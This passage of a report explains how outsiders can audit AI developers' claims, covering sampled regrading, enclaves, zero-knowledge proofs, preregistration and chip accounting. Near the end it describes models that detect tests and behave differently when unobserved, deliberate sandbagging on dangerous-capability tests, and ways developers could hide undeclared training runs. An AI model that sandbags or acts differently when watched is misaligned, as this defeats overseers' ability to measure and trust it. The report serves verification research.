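If one of the 149 grades is wrong, the auditor cannot confirm the claim, because the calculation allowed for no errors. Hall and colleagues explain that an audit designed only to detect errors becomes risk-limiting if a single error triggers a full count. Regrading 10,000 answers because of one error would be wasteful, so an auditor who expects a few errors should decide before drawing the sample to use a method that allows for them.

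One such method keeps a running score, as a ballot-polling audit does. The score compares two possibilities: that 2% of items are overstated, which could make the claim false, and that only 0.5% are. Each item that is not overstated multiplies the score by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015, and each overstated item multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The claim passes when the score reaches 20.

| Overstated items found | Items checked before the claim passes |
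|---|---|
| 0 | 198 |
| 1 | 290 |
| 2 | 382 |

This tolerance means the auditor has to check 198 items instead of 149 when there are no mistakes. The method can also lead to a full check when the claim is true. For example, if 1.5% of items are overstated, the model really scored 95.5%, but the running score tends to shrink, so the auditor will probably have to regrade everything.

If each answer takes three minutes to grade, regrading 149 takes less than eight hours. Regrading all 10,000 is possible but takes 500 hours, or about three months for one person. When questions have a fixed answer, as in a multiple-choice test, a program can regrade the whole test in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to sample. Sampling is most useful when grading needs expert judgement, as it may when the grader must decide whether an answer would help someone build a weapon.

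### Regrading, rerunning and asking new questions

The audit above regrades outputs that the developer saved. It works like a ballot-comparison audit, which *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) calls a card-level comparison. The saved output corresponds to the ballot, and its grade corresponds to the machine's reading. Regrading can expose wrong grades, but the auditor must check separately whether the model produced the outputs.

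An auditor can instead rerun the model on randomly chosen test questions and grade the new answers. This can expose outputs that the developer invented or edited, if the auditor has the right model and the original test conditions.

Neither audit shows whether the model would do as well on questions it has never seen. To test that, the auditor has to draw fresh questions of the same kind.

| Audit | What it can expose | Items needed if the 97% is correct | Full check |
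|---|---|---|---|
| Regrade saved outputs | Wrong grades | 149, if every grade is right | Regrade all 10,000 |
| Rerun the model | Outputs the model does not produce | 149 if its outputs repeat exactly, about 610 on average if they vary | Run the whole test again |
| Ask new questions | A score that depends on having seen the test | About 610 on average, if the new questions are equally hard | None |

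An audit that uses new questions cannot end in a full count, because nobody can ask every possible question. If the evidence stays weak, the auditor can only keep writing more questions. A low score on the new questions also does not prove that the developer misreported the old score, since the new questions may be harder.

*CELEUS* (2026), a method for estimating a model's performance from fewer graded answers, separates the score on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population they came from. If the N questions are a random sample of that population, then with probability 1 − α the two figures differ by at most

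√(ln(2/α) / 2N)

With α at 5%, this is 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 questions, so a correct score of 97% would still support a claim of more than 95% on the wider population. For 500 questions it is 6.1 points. But the formula assumes that the developer fixed the model before anyone drew the questions. If the model was trained on the test, even a perfect regrade gives little evidence of how the model will do on new questions.

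Rankings can have very small margins. In tests on data modelled on a public leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Lottery* found that the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time when a different sample of questions could have been drawn. A developer that claims first place may therefore have graded every answer correctly and still not have the best model.

### Answers that change from run to run

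Randomness in a model's outputs does not affect regrading, because the saved answers stay the same, but it makes a big difference to rerunning. The model may answer question 612 correctly in the developer's test and wrongly in the auditor's, even if the developer reported the first answer honestly.

The auditor then has to test the model's average chance of answering correctly, which is more like polling ballots than comparing them with a machine's record. Each right answer multiplies the running score by 0.97/0.95 and each wrong one by 0.03/0.05. If the model's average chance is really 97%, the running score takes about 610 answers to reach 20, roughly four times as many as in a comparison where every item matches.

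Running the whole test twice would usually give scores within half a percentage point of each other on 10,000 questions, or within about two points on 500. A two-point lead is therefore probably not due to chance on the larger test, but it could be on the smaller one.

Comparing the wording of two answers is a poor alternative to grading them. In a small experiment, *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) used a similarity score to compare recorded answers with new ones. A fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest reruns and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But it accepted made-up answers to the *same* question in 27 of 29 trials, each with five reruns. More reruns did not help, because the made-up answers were similar enough to pass. Setting a separate threshold for each answer, based on how much its reruns varied, caught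 the made-up answers in 19 of the 29 trials.

### Grades that people dispute

An election official can rule on an unclear ballot, but when two experts disagree about whether an essay deserves a pass, neither has the final say. Before drawing the sample, the auditor therefore needs a written grading rule and someone to settle disputes. Alternatively, the auditor can count every disputed pass as a fail, just as election auditors assume the worst about a missing ballot. This is safe, but if experts dispute 3% of all items, the reported 97% falls to 94% in the worst case, and even a full regrade cannot confirm the claim.

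Disputes affect all three audits. Rerunning the model or asking new questions can also create more disputes, because the auditor has to grade answers that nobody has graded before.

Many tests use another AI model to grade answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) warns that such a grader judges an answer's plausibility rather than its truth, so it can pass a confident fabrication. An auditor who regrades with the same model will probably repeat the original grader's mistakes and find no discrepancy. Most of the nine benchmarks the paper surveys avoid this by checking results against known values.

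Automatic grading can also mark correct answers wrong. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* describes how the AI company Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 model submissions in February 2025, after finding that its grading program had rejected some correct answers to a maths test because of their formatting. The average score on that test rose by 4.66 percentage points, more than twice the lead in the invented example.

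When grading is most of the work, choosing a better sample of answers to grade can reduce it. *CELEUS* grades the answers predicted to be most informative and uses estimates for the rest. It needed 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than earlier methods to reach the same precision, but the tested model still has to answer every question.

### Tests that take an AI agent many steps

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The developer has to save the full transcript, and often the final state of the files or database, so that the run can be regraded. Reading a transcript takes much longer than marking an answer. The US standards agency NIST describes a tool that gives each transcript to several AI reviewers, along with the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer explains its judgement and cites the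 relevant messages, and the tool combines their scores. An auditor could use a similar tool to find suspicious runs, but would still need a trustworthy way to decide each case.

The closest published work to a risk-limiting audit of a score is *GateAudit* (Panda, 2026), which confirms which of several agents solved the most tasks in a fixed set, with a stated limit on the chance of naming the wrong winner. It checks provisional results rather than a developer's report. These results might come from stopping every run after 40 steps. Runs that finish by then count as settled, and the audit continues some of the others until it has enough evidence.

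Close contests require large samples here as well. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, ordinary comparison audits used 84% to 99% of all possible runs when the agents' scores were close. With 12 agents and 500 tasks, Panda's method needed 38% of the runs, compared with 76% for a sequential test without the 40-step shortcut. These figures come from truncating the logs of finished runs. In live trials with 18 tasks, the statistical stopping rule was never triggered, and the savings came from the shortcut.

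The live trials also show why an auditor may fail to reproduce an honest result. Panda ran the same four agents on the same 18 tasks using two types of NVIDIA chip, with settings meant to make the outputs repeatable. One agent won on one chip by solving seven tasks but solved only four on the other, where a different agent won on a tie-break. Small rounding differences had changed what the agents did. In another trial, 3 of 26 resumed runs ended differently even on the same type of chip. An auditor who reruns agent tasks must therefore either use the same hardware and carefully control the software, or treat the results as random.

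A full rerun may still be affordable. In Panda's accounts, about 9,090 runs of software tasks cost $4,060, or about 45 cents each. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $4,500, though tasks that take an agent hours could cost far more. New agent tasks may be the most expensive option, since someone has to write each task, build its environment and check that it can be solved.

### A risk-limiting audit of fairness

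Fairness claims can also have a threshold. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, a hiring procedure's selection rate for each group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If a tool recommends 50% of male applicants for interview, it should recommend at least 40% of female applicants.

*Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a senior thesis at Princeton University, adapts risk-limiting audits to this rule. The auditor needs to see only the tool's decisions, not how it works inside. As they sample decisions, they update a sequential test, stopping early if the tool clearly complies. If compliance isn't clear, they can request more data. One version of the test compares two groups and another compares several.

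The thesis tested these audits on employment data collected for New York City's Local Law 144. According to *Auditing Work* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to implement a law requiring independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Employers that use these tools must hire an outside auditor every year and publish the results.

The thesis reports that the audits detected every violation in its experiments, though this does not guarantee that the method will always do so. When there were several groups, the audits confirmed fairness after sampling an average of 66% of the data. This saves far less work than checking 149 items out of 10,000, probably in part because the auditor has to estimate a selection rate for every group instead of comparing decisions with a committed record.

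The guarantee covers the tool's behavior, not the accuracy of its developer's report. Suppose a developer reports that women are selected at 95% of the rate for men, but the real figure is 82%. The tool still satisfies the four-fifths rule, so it should pass the audit even though the report is false.

### Testing a model by betting against it

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of running score to look for unfairness. Imagine a sceptic who starts with one dollar and bets that a lender's model favours group A over group B. The auditor repeatedly draws one applicant from each group. If the model approves only the applicant from A, the sceptic's money grows by 20%. If it approves only the applicant from B, the money shrinks by 20%. Otherwise it stays the same.

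If the model approves both groups at the same rate, these bets are fair and the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the sceptic needs about 100 pairs on average to reach $20. In the actual method, the sceptic adjusts the direction and size of each bet based on earlier results, so the auditor does not have to guess which group the model favours. Halving the gap between the approval rates roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, as in a polling audit.

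The main difference from a risk-limiting audit is the starting assumption. Chugg and colleagues assume that the model is fair and look for evidence that it isn't, so the 5% limit protects the developer from a false accusation. A risk-limiting audit assumes that the claim is false, which protects the public from a false pass. If the sceptic never reaches $20, that doesn't show that the model is fair. To show fairness, the auditor would have to choose a tolerance, such as a gap of five percentage points, and test the assumption that the real gap is larger.

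Chugg and colleagues used credit, census and health insurance data to compare the betting method with conventional tests that an auditor repeats after each new batch of data. The conventional tests flagged fair models as unfair far too often unless they were corrected for repeated testing, and the corrected tests generally took longer than betting to detect unfair models. Betting also detected unfairness when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through.

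Later researchers have had the same difficulty with small margins. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, test whether the gap between two groups exceeds a set limit, and find that audits of models close to the limit often end without a conclusion. Seeing the model's numerical scores as well as its decisions sometimes reduces the number of queries, but helps less near the limit. Their stopping rule is a practical guide and does not guarantee an exact error rate, so it would need changes to work as a risk-limiting audit.

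*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) applies betting-style tests to AI services that charge by the token, and *E-valuator* (2025) applies them to programs that judge whether an agent is completing its task correctly.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose which kind of case to examine next after seeing each result. The auditor is looking for a group of cases on which the model performs below a required level, and sometimes reaches a firm conclusion after only 20 observations. If the auditor finds no such group, a more skilled auditor still might. Cases chosen this way also cannot establish average performance, so an auditor who wants to confirm the developer's 97% score still has to draw questions at random.

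## How can outsiders know that the reported test was run on the real model?

An auditor who regrades a developer's saved answers can confirm that the grades are right, but a correctly graded score can still mislead people. In the small run, the developer reported that its model answered 410 of 500 questions correctly, or 82%. Suppose all the grades are right and the pass mark is 80%. The result could still be misleading in four ways:

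- The developer tested one model and released another.
- The model saw the test questions during training.
- The developer tested many versions of the model and reported only the best result.
- The developer chose the 80% pass mark after seeing the score.

Some of this has happened with real models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Singh and colleagues found that a leading lab had tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top scorer.

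### Proving which model earned the score

A developer can publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a score came from those weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system for this. The developer runs the model on each test question and proves that weights with the published fingerprint produced the answer. Anyone can then check the proofs and calculate the score without seeing the weights.

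These proofs show that a model with the reported score exists, but customers also want to know that they are using that model. South and colleagues therefore let a customer challenge any answer, and the developer must then prove that the same weights produced it. The developer can send answers immediately and prove them only when challenged, so customers don't have to wait for a proof with every answer.

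Random challenges work like the spot checks described earlier. Suppose the developer secretly sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model. If customers challenge 59 randomly chosen answers, there is a 95% chance that the developer will be unable to prove at least one. As in a Benaloh challenge, the developer must give each answer before learning whether anyone will challenge that answer. It must also record any random choices the model made, or it could not reproduce an honest answer.

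South and colleagues tried their system only on small models, such as classifiers for handwritten digits and a small language model designed to replicate GPT-2. Each token the language model generated needed its own proof, so long answers took a lot of computation. The proofs also revealed the model's general design.

Such a proof, like a signed score from an enclave, would still be valid if the developer had trained the model on the test questions.

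### Choosing the test after the developer fixes the weights

In zkLLMPoT, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test, because it has to commit to the weights before it sees the questions:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores count as a pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the developer.
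4. The developer runs the model on them and proves what it scored.

This also prevents anyone from changing the pass mark, because the auditor sets it in step 1. The score is usually the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the test texts. The auditor can instead measure how well the model picks the right labels, how much its loss differs between two groups of texts, or how readily it refuses.

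For each text, the developer has to prove only one pass through the finished model. Liang and colleagues report that for a text of 512 tokens, this takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The auditor can check the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer does this only once. At 50 seconds each, proving the results for 500 texts would take about seven hours on one chip.

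However, nobody has timed a complete audit. Liang and colleagues timed the model's main operations separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times. They estimated some of the times from measurements at other sizes. Nobody else was using the chip during their measurements, and they found that the same work could take up to 70 times as long when others were.

The proof applies to a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, so someone would still have to check that this copy behaves like the one customers use. The developer also sees the questions in step 3 and could train its next model on them, so the auditor needs new questions for every audit. Questions from a public test won't do, because the model may have learned the answers long before the developer made any commitment.

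### Keeping both the test and the weights secret

One reason to run a test in a secure enclave is that the developer never sees the questions, so the auditor can reuse them. Attestable Audits, a 2025 design by Schnabl and colleagues, puts the enclave's signed score in a public log.

After the test, the developer serves customers from another enclave, which stops if the weights it receives do not match the fingerprint in the log. With each answer, the customer gets a signed statement linking the question and answer to the tested model and its score. These checks would also expose the mistake if the developer released the wrong version by accident.

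The prototype was slow, mainly because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, at fewer than two tokens per second, compared with about 200 on a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 on a GPU. Running the model without a GPU multiplied the cost by about 22, and the enclave multiplied it by a further 2.2.

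Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory. The compressed copy scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on a GPU, partly because it could take in longer texts. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could test the copy and release the original, since the enclave can certify that it made the copy from the original. But a difference of 7.5 points could easily decide whether a model passes, so it would be safer to test the model that customers will use.

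Newer chips have removed much of this difficulty. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) used GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, as its test model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the model on eight NVIDIA H200 chips with their enclave protection switched on. The protection added about 7% to the running time in ordinary use.

The overhead rose to between 33% and 38% when Pour Demain used a tool that copies out the model's internal calculations, which an auditor might want to examine for signs of hidden behaviour. Most of the increase came because the tool runs the model in a way that sends many more messages between the GPU and the main processor, and the chips have to encrypt every message. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid part of the delay. They write for Tinfoil, which provided the enclave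 service and has an interest in showing that it is practical.

### The double-blind pilot

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. "Double-blind" here means the evaluators cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to keeping exam questions from a student until the exam.

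Google DeepMind worked with four partners. OpenMined is a nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the test. AVERI is an AI auditing institute, MLCommons produces the AILuminate safety benchmark, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute supplied its own test.

An earlier trial used the same approach without any secrets to protect. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the organization worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute to test an open model in an enclave. The trial used GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, according to Trask and colleagues.

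In the 2026 pilot, AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the model's answers. The Singapore institute separately tested the same model with private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

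The full method, as Trask and colleagues describe it, goes like this:

1. One side rents a machine and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special powers.
2. Both sides get a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and check it.
3. Each side uploads its code along with its weights or prompts, and can black out parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
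4. A program checks that the blacked-out code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
5. When both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them.

Step 4 is included because an enclave protects its contents only from people outside it. If Google's own code inside the enclave copied the prompts and sent them out, the enclave would still run that code and sign a correct statement that it had done so.

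The pilot did not fully meet this requirement. Gemini runs on proprietary Google code, and the team decided that replacing all of it with open-source functions would take too much engineering. Some of the code was therefore neither inspected nor checked against the approved list. AVERI accepted this knowingly and had to trust that the unchecked code would not leak the prompts or change the answers.

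AVERI also had to trust Google about the machine. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the fingerprints it should have, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But they cannot rebuild the system and compare fingerprints, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this means people have to trust Google more.

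The arrangement assumes that the cloud provider and the chipmaker will not collude. That assumption is fairly safe for a hospital renting a machine from Google, because Google has little reason to attack the hospital. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider also owned the model being tested. Renting from another company would give the auditor more independence, but the developer would have to trust that company's machines with its weights.

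Isaac and colleagues write that the pilot could "cryptographically verify" that the model and the test data both stayed private. That claim is too strong for the test data, given the unchecked code. The pilot still improves on sending the questions through an API, where the developer receives them in plain text and the evaluator relies on the developer's promise not to keep them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either.

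The technical report on the pilot doesn't give the number of prompts or the model's scores. It also doesn't describe a way for a customer to check that the Gemini model answering through the API has the weights that AVERI tested. To provide that check, Google would need something like the signed answers in Attestable Audits. The pilot mainly showed that a large developer and an outside evaluator could agree on a machine that both were willing to send their secrets to.

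Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck was legal agreements and code review, not computing. They want to standardise the process until checking an evaluation is as easy as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. The largest models need many machines, so the team plans to extend the method to clusters of chips. In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined on similar methods.

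### Registering the test before running it

A signed result from an enclave can still be the best of many results. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 82%. If their mistakes are independent, the best will score about 85% on a 500-question test by luck alone. The developer can publish that result with a valid proof, without disclosing the other 26.

Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering their trials in advance. An AI developer could likewise publish which model it will test, which questions it will use, how many times it will run the test, and what score counts as a pass. Readers would then expect a result and could ask why if none appeared.

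PRML is a small open-source tool for registering AI evaluations. Its maker describes it in a funding appeal on the site Manifund. Before running a test, the developer fills in a file with nine fields, including the measure, the dataset and the pass mark. The tool hashes the file, and an independent service signs the hash with the date and time. Anyone can then check whether the criteria in a published report match the registered ones.

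The maker claims only that this proves "the bar was locked first", not that the result is correct. PRML cannot yet link the registered criteria to evidence from the test run, so a developer could register criteria honestly and then invent a score.

Few evaluations provide even this much evidence. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme in which companies have their AI systems tested, asks participants to publish their pass marks. PRML's maker read all 29 of the sandbox's published case studies and could work out the rule for passing in only three, and only one gave an explicit number. Another project, Evaluation Cards, has a field for advance registration in its records of 635 benchmarks, and found it filled in for none of them. PRML's maker is using these figures to raise money, but has published the Singapore findings document by document, so others can check them.

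One assurance firm told PRML's maker that the firm's own plans already fix the criteria before testing starts. That may be enough for a client who trusts the firm, but the public usually sees only the final report, which gives the pass mark and the score together and does not show whether the pass mark was set first.

A timestamp does not show what the developer did before registering. If the test is public, the developer can privately try all 27 versions, register the best one with a pass mark of 80%, and then run the test again as the official run. That rerun would be genuine. If the model's answers vary from run to run, its score may fall because the earlier one was partly luck, but if they repeat exactly, the developer already knows the score.

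Advance registration therefore works best with a test that the developer cannot run alone. If an auditor holds the questions and they are used only inside an enclave, the auditor knows how many times the test has been run on each model. The auditor and developer can agree to publish every result, including failures. They also need a rule against registering several sets of criteria and later citing the most convenient one. One way to enforce this rule would be the scheme by Karamuk and colleagues in the previous section, in which servers reject a second commitment under the same name.

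### Safety cases that others can replay

Before releasing a model, some developers publish a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk of harm is acceptably low. Much of the evidence comes from tests that only the developer has seen in full. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, has proposed a way for others to repeat those tests.

Tang compares AI models with proprietary operating systems. A company can keep control of its system and still publish a fingerprint of every component, so that two people can confirm they are using the same version. AI developers do not usually do this, and a model with the same name may be different tomorrow. Tang suggests that developers should:

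1. Include a fingerprint in the name of every model they release, and run the model in a way that lets others reproduce its answers exactly.
2. Run the safety tests in an enclave that records the complete transcripts, fingerprints the inputs and signs the record.
3. Deposit an exact copy of the released system with someone else, to be made public under conditions fixed in advance.

The developer might release the copy once other openly available models are at least as capable in every risk area the developer tracks. Releasing it then would add little danger, and anyone could check its fingerprint and rerun the original tests. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model produced particular answers.

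The delayed release, the most unusual part of the proposal, would come too late to stop a developer from launching a dangerous model on false evidence. But developers would have more reason to report their tests honestly if they knew the public could eventually repeat them. The deposit also creates a second copy of the weights that could be stolen, and someone has to decide when the release conditions are met.

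Replaying the test exactly would require suitable hardware and software years later. The same agents can solve different tasks on two types of chip, as Panda's trials in the previous section showed. The fingerprint would also have to cover everything that affects the answers. A fingerprint of the weights alone would still match if the developer removed a safety filter or changed the model's standing instructions.

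A safety case's argument may be weak even if every test in it can be replayed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's public argument that its models are not capable of scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers raised substantial new concerns that affected how much the safety case could cover. They found these concerns by examining the reasoning, which replaying the tests would not check.

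### When a genuine score is not enough

Even if a developer proves that the reported test was run on the real model, the test may not measure the danger people care about. MLCommons warns that a good result on its safety benchmark "does not mean that your model is safe", only that the test has not identified critical weaknesses. An early version of the benchmark left out several important hazards because they were impractical to test. Experts wrote its prompts to be clear and easy to assess, so the prompts may not resemble requests from someone trying to get around a model's safeguards. Liang and colleagues likewise caution against reading a zkLLMPoT certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

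A model may also behave differently when nobody is testing it. Ballot-marking devices pose the same problem, because a device could limit its cheating to voters who do not look like testers. An enclave hides the questions from the developer, but the model still has to read them, and a list of direct requests for help with chemical weapons looks very much like a safety test. If the model detects the test and refuses every request, the enclave will sign a correct record of those refusals.

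A model can also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. In an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to underperform and mixed them with decoys. A second team tried to identify which models were underperforming and on which tests. Its ten methods included studying the models' answers, examining their internal calculations and training them further to bring out hidden abilities. The results were mixed, even though the second team had far more access to the models than an outsider with an API has.

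## What must outsiders still take on trust?

Suppose an auditor replays a random sample of steps from the small run and every one matches, and an enclave signs the finished model's test score. Anyone who relies on these results still has to assume that the developer's record is complete, that the hardware's reports are accurate, that nobody influenced the random draw, and that the auditor was competent and independent.

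Election officials can test similar assumptions fairly simply by comparing the number of ballots with the register of voters, rolling dice in public and letting both parties watch. In an audit of an AI developer, the random draw is almost as easy to check, but it is much harder to check that the records are complete.

### Training runs that nobody declared

A perfect record of one training run gives no information about any other run. If the developer used the same eight chips the next night to train a second model to write malicious code, the record of the first run would still be accurate and every replay would still match it.

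An auditor can check a claim about one model, such as "we trained this model on these documents," without knowing what else the developer trained, as long as the training record goes back to random starting weights. But "we have not trained anything more capable than this" and "we test every model before our staff use it" are claims about the whole company, and an auditor cannot confirm them using only the records that the company chooses to hand over.

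Large developers have many models. Brundage and colleagues mention internal research models, previews for partners, versions fine-tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with more permissions than the public product. An audit may correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss a riskier model elsewhere. If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do, but this helps only if the auditor knows that something is missing.

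Election officials know how many ballots they printed, but auditors have no equivalent total for a developer's training runs. Every run uses chips, however, and chips are easier to count.

### Accounting for the chips

Suppose the developer of the small model owns 20 chips, which gives it 20 × 168 = 3,360 chip-hours in a week. The small run used eight chips for ten hours, or 80 chip-hours. If everything the developer declares for that week, including idle time, totals 3,200 chip-hours, the missing 160 would be enough for two more runs of the same size.

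Accounts like these limit the size of an undeclared run but cannot rule one out. If the auditor's measurements are accurate to within 5%, up to 168 chip-hours could go unnoticed. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips, the half of a secret run that exceeded the limit occupied at least 3,800 chips for 30 days. That could be as little as 3.8% of the developer's capacity, so an auditor would need a margin of error smaller than 5% to be sure of noticing it.

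Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that developers describe their declared uses of chips accurately, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Replay, enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs help check declared uses. To find undeclared ones, inspectors have to account for all the work in known data centres and look for unknown data centres.

Baker and colleagues describe six kinds of evidence, which they call layers.

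| Layer | How it could help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | Inspectors may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and check it against declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
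| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much computing took place | Someone has to make and install the sensors, and probably build separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations through a protected channel | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees and look for inconsistencies | Some employees may be able to lie convincingly |
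| National intelligence | Governments gather their own evidence | Other parties find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, and that a combination would be stronger because the layers are largely independent. If three completely independent layers each had a 60% chance of revealing a hidden run, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.4³, or about 6%.

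The 60% is invented, and some of the layers would probably fail together. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews both work less well when only a few loyal employees know about a run. Baker and colleagues themselves say it is unclear how effective any of the three layers that rely on people or intelligence agencies would be.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A fine-tuning run on eight chips would be far too small to count, even if it removed a model's safeguards. They accept this to avoid intruding on smaller projects. They warn that monitoring could also expose secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever does it.

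### Recording the traffic between machines

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, relies mainly on network taps. It works like this:

1. Taps capture data passing between the data centre's machines.
2. They hash the data and sign the hashes. The inspector receives only the signed hashes, and the data centre's owner keeps the data.
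3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure group of computers with no outside network connection.
4. These computers rerun the work, compare the results and release an answer in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

The main advantage of taps is that the developer no longer writes its own record. In ReplayAudit, the developer logs each step and could leave out a second run. If taps cover all the machines, a second run also produces hashes, and the owner has to explain any that the inspector selects.

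Suppose a data centre handles ten million pieces of work a day and 1% of them belong to an undeclared project. By the Rule of Three, an inspector who checked 300 pieces at random would have about a 95% chance of drawing at least one from that project, but would still need to recognise it as undeclared work.

Innocent mismatches are a bigger problem at this scale. If hardware errors caused one honest piece of work in 100,000 not to match, an inspector who checked 100,000 pieces a day would get about one false alarm a day. Treating each as cheating would soon destroy an agreement between rival countries, but routinely dismissing them would give a cheat an excuse. The design therefore calls for tests to find out which false alarms are common, and for a procedure in which the owner discloses more and more until both sides know whether the cause was error or dishonesty. The draft includes a request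 for readers' ideas for this procedure.

The taps cover only data centres that inspectors know about. The institute hopes to keep the cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%, but these figures are not measurements. The design is a working draft, published partly so that specialists can point out its mistakes.

### Which parts exist

In May 2026, over 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how third parties could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' summary, shows that work on finished models is further along than work on training.

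Many modern processors and some AI chips already have enclaves. Proving which version of a model is running seems feasible with current methods, and it can also help developers detect tampering by their own employees. Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights. However, current enclaves are typically impractical for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

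Other methods were at an earlier stage. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype for rerunning a model and comparing its outputs, allowing for small differences between runs. Amir Nuriyev and Gabriel Kulp described initial work on using a chip's power consumption to tell broadly what kind of job it is running. Mauricio Baker outlined a proposal to make data centres prove what their chips hold in memory, or that they have erased it, which might avoid changes to the hardware. The summary lists evidence about training, including the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research.

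ReplayAudit and Training Witnesses, which appeared later in 2026, are working prototypes for checking a declared training run. For undeclared runs, the most readily available methods rely on people. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as ready to implement, but expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

When a developer says it has no undeclared models, outsiders are mostly relying on the company's honesty and on the chance that an employee would speak up if that were false.

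### Trusting the hardware

Outsiders have to trust an enclave's makers and assume that nobody has tampered with the machine. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so the machine may also need an enclosure that prevents or records tampering.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes that neither side will trust the other's chips, even after inspecting them, so each side relies on chips it made itself. Several simple devices with parts from different suppliers calculate the taps' hashes, and the two sides compare the results. The data centre's owner also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they are not leaking its secrets. Cameras and possibly guards watch the equipment, and inspectors examine randomly chosen parts of it.

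This would make sense for a treaty between the United States and China, but it would be excessive for a client who pays a company to fine-tune a model. The client could instead replay a few steps on another make of chip, as Gensyn's Open-1B allows. The replay should reveal any hidden fault in the first make that changed the results. This comes close to software independence if the client also has independent arithmetic software.

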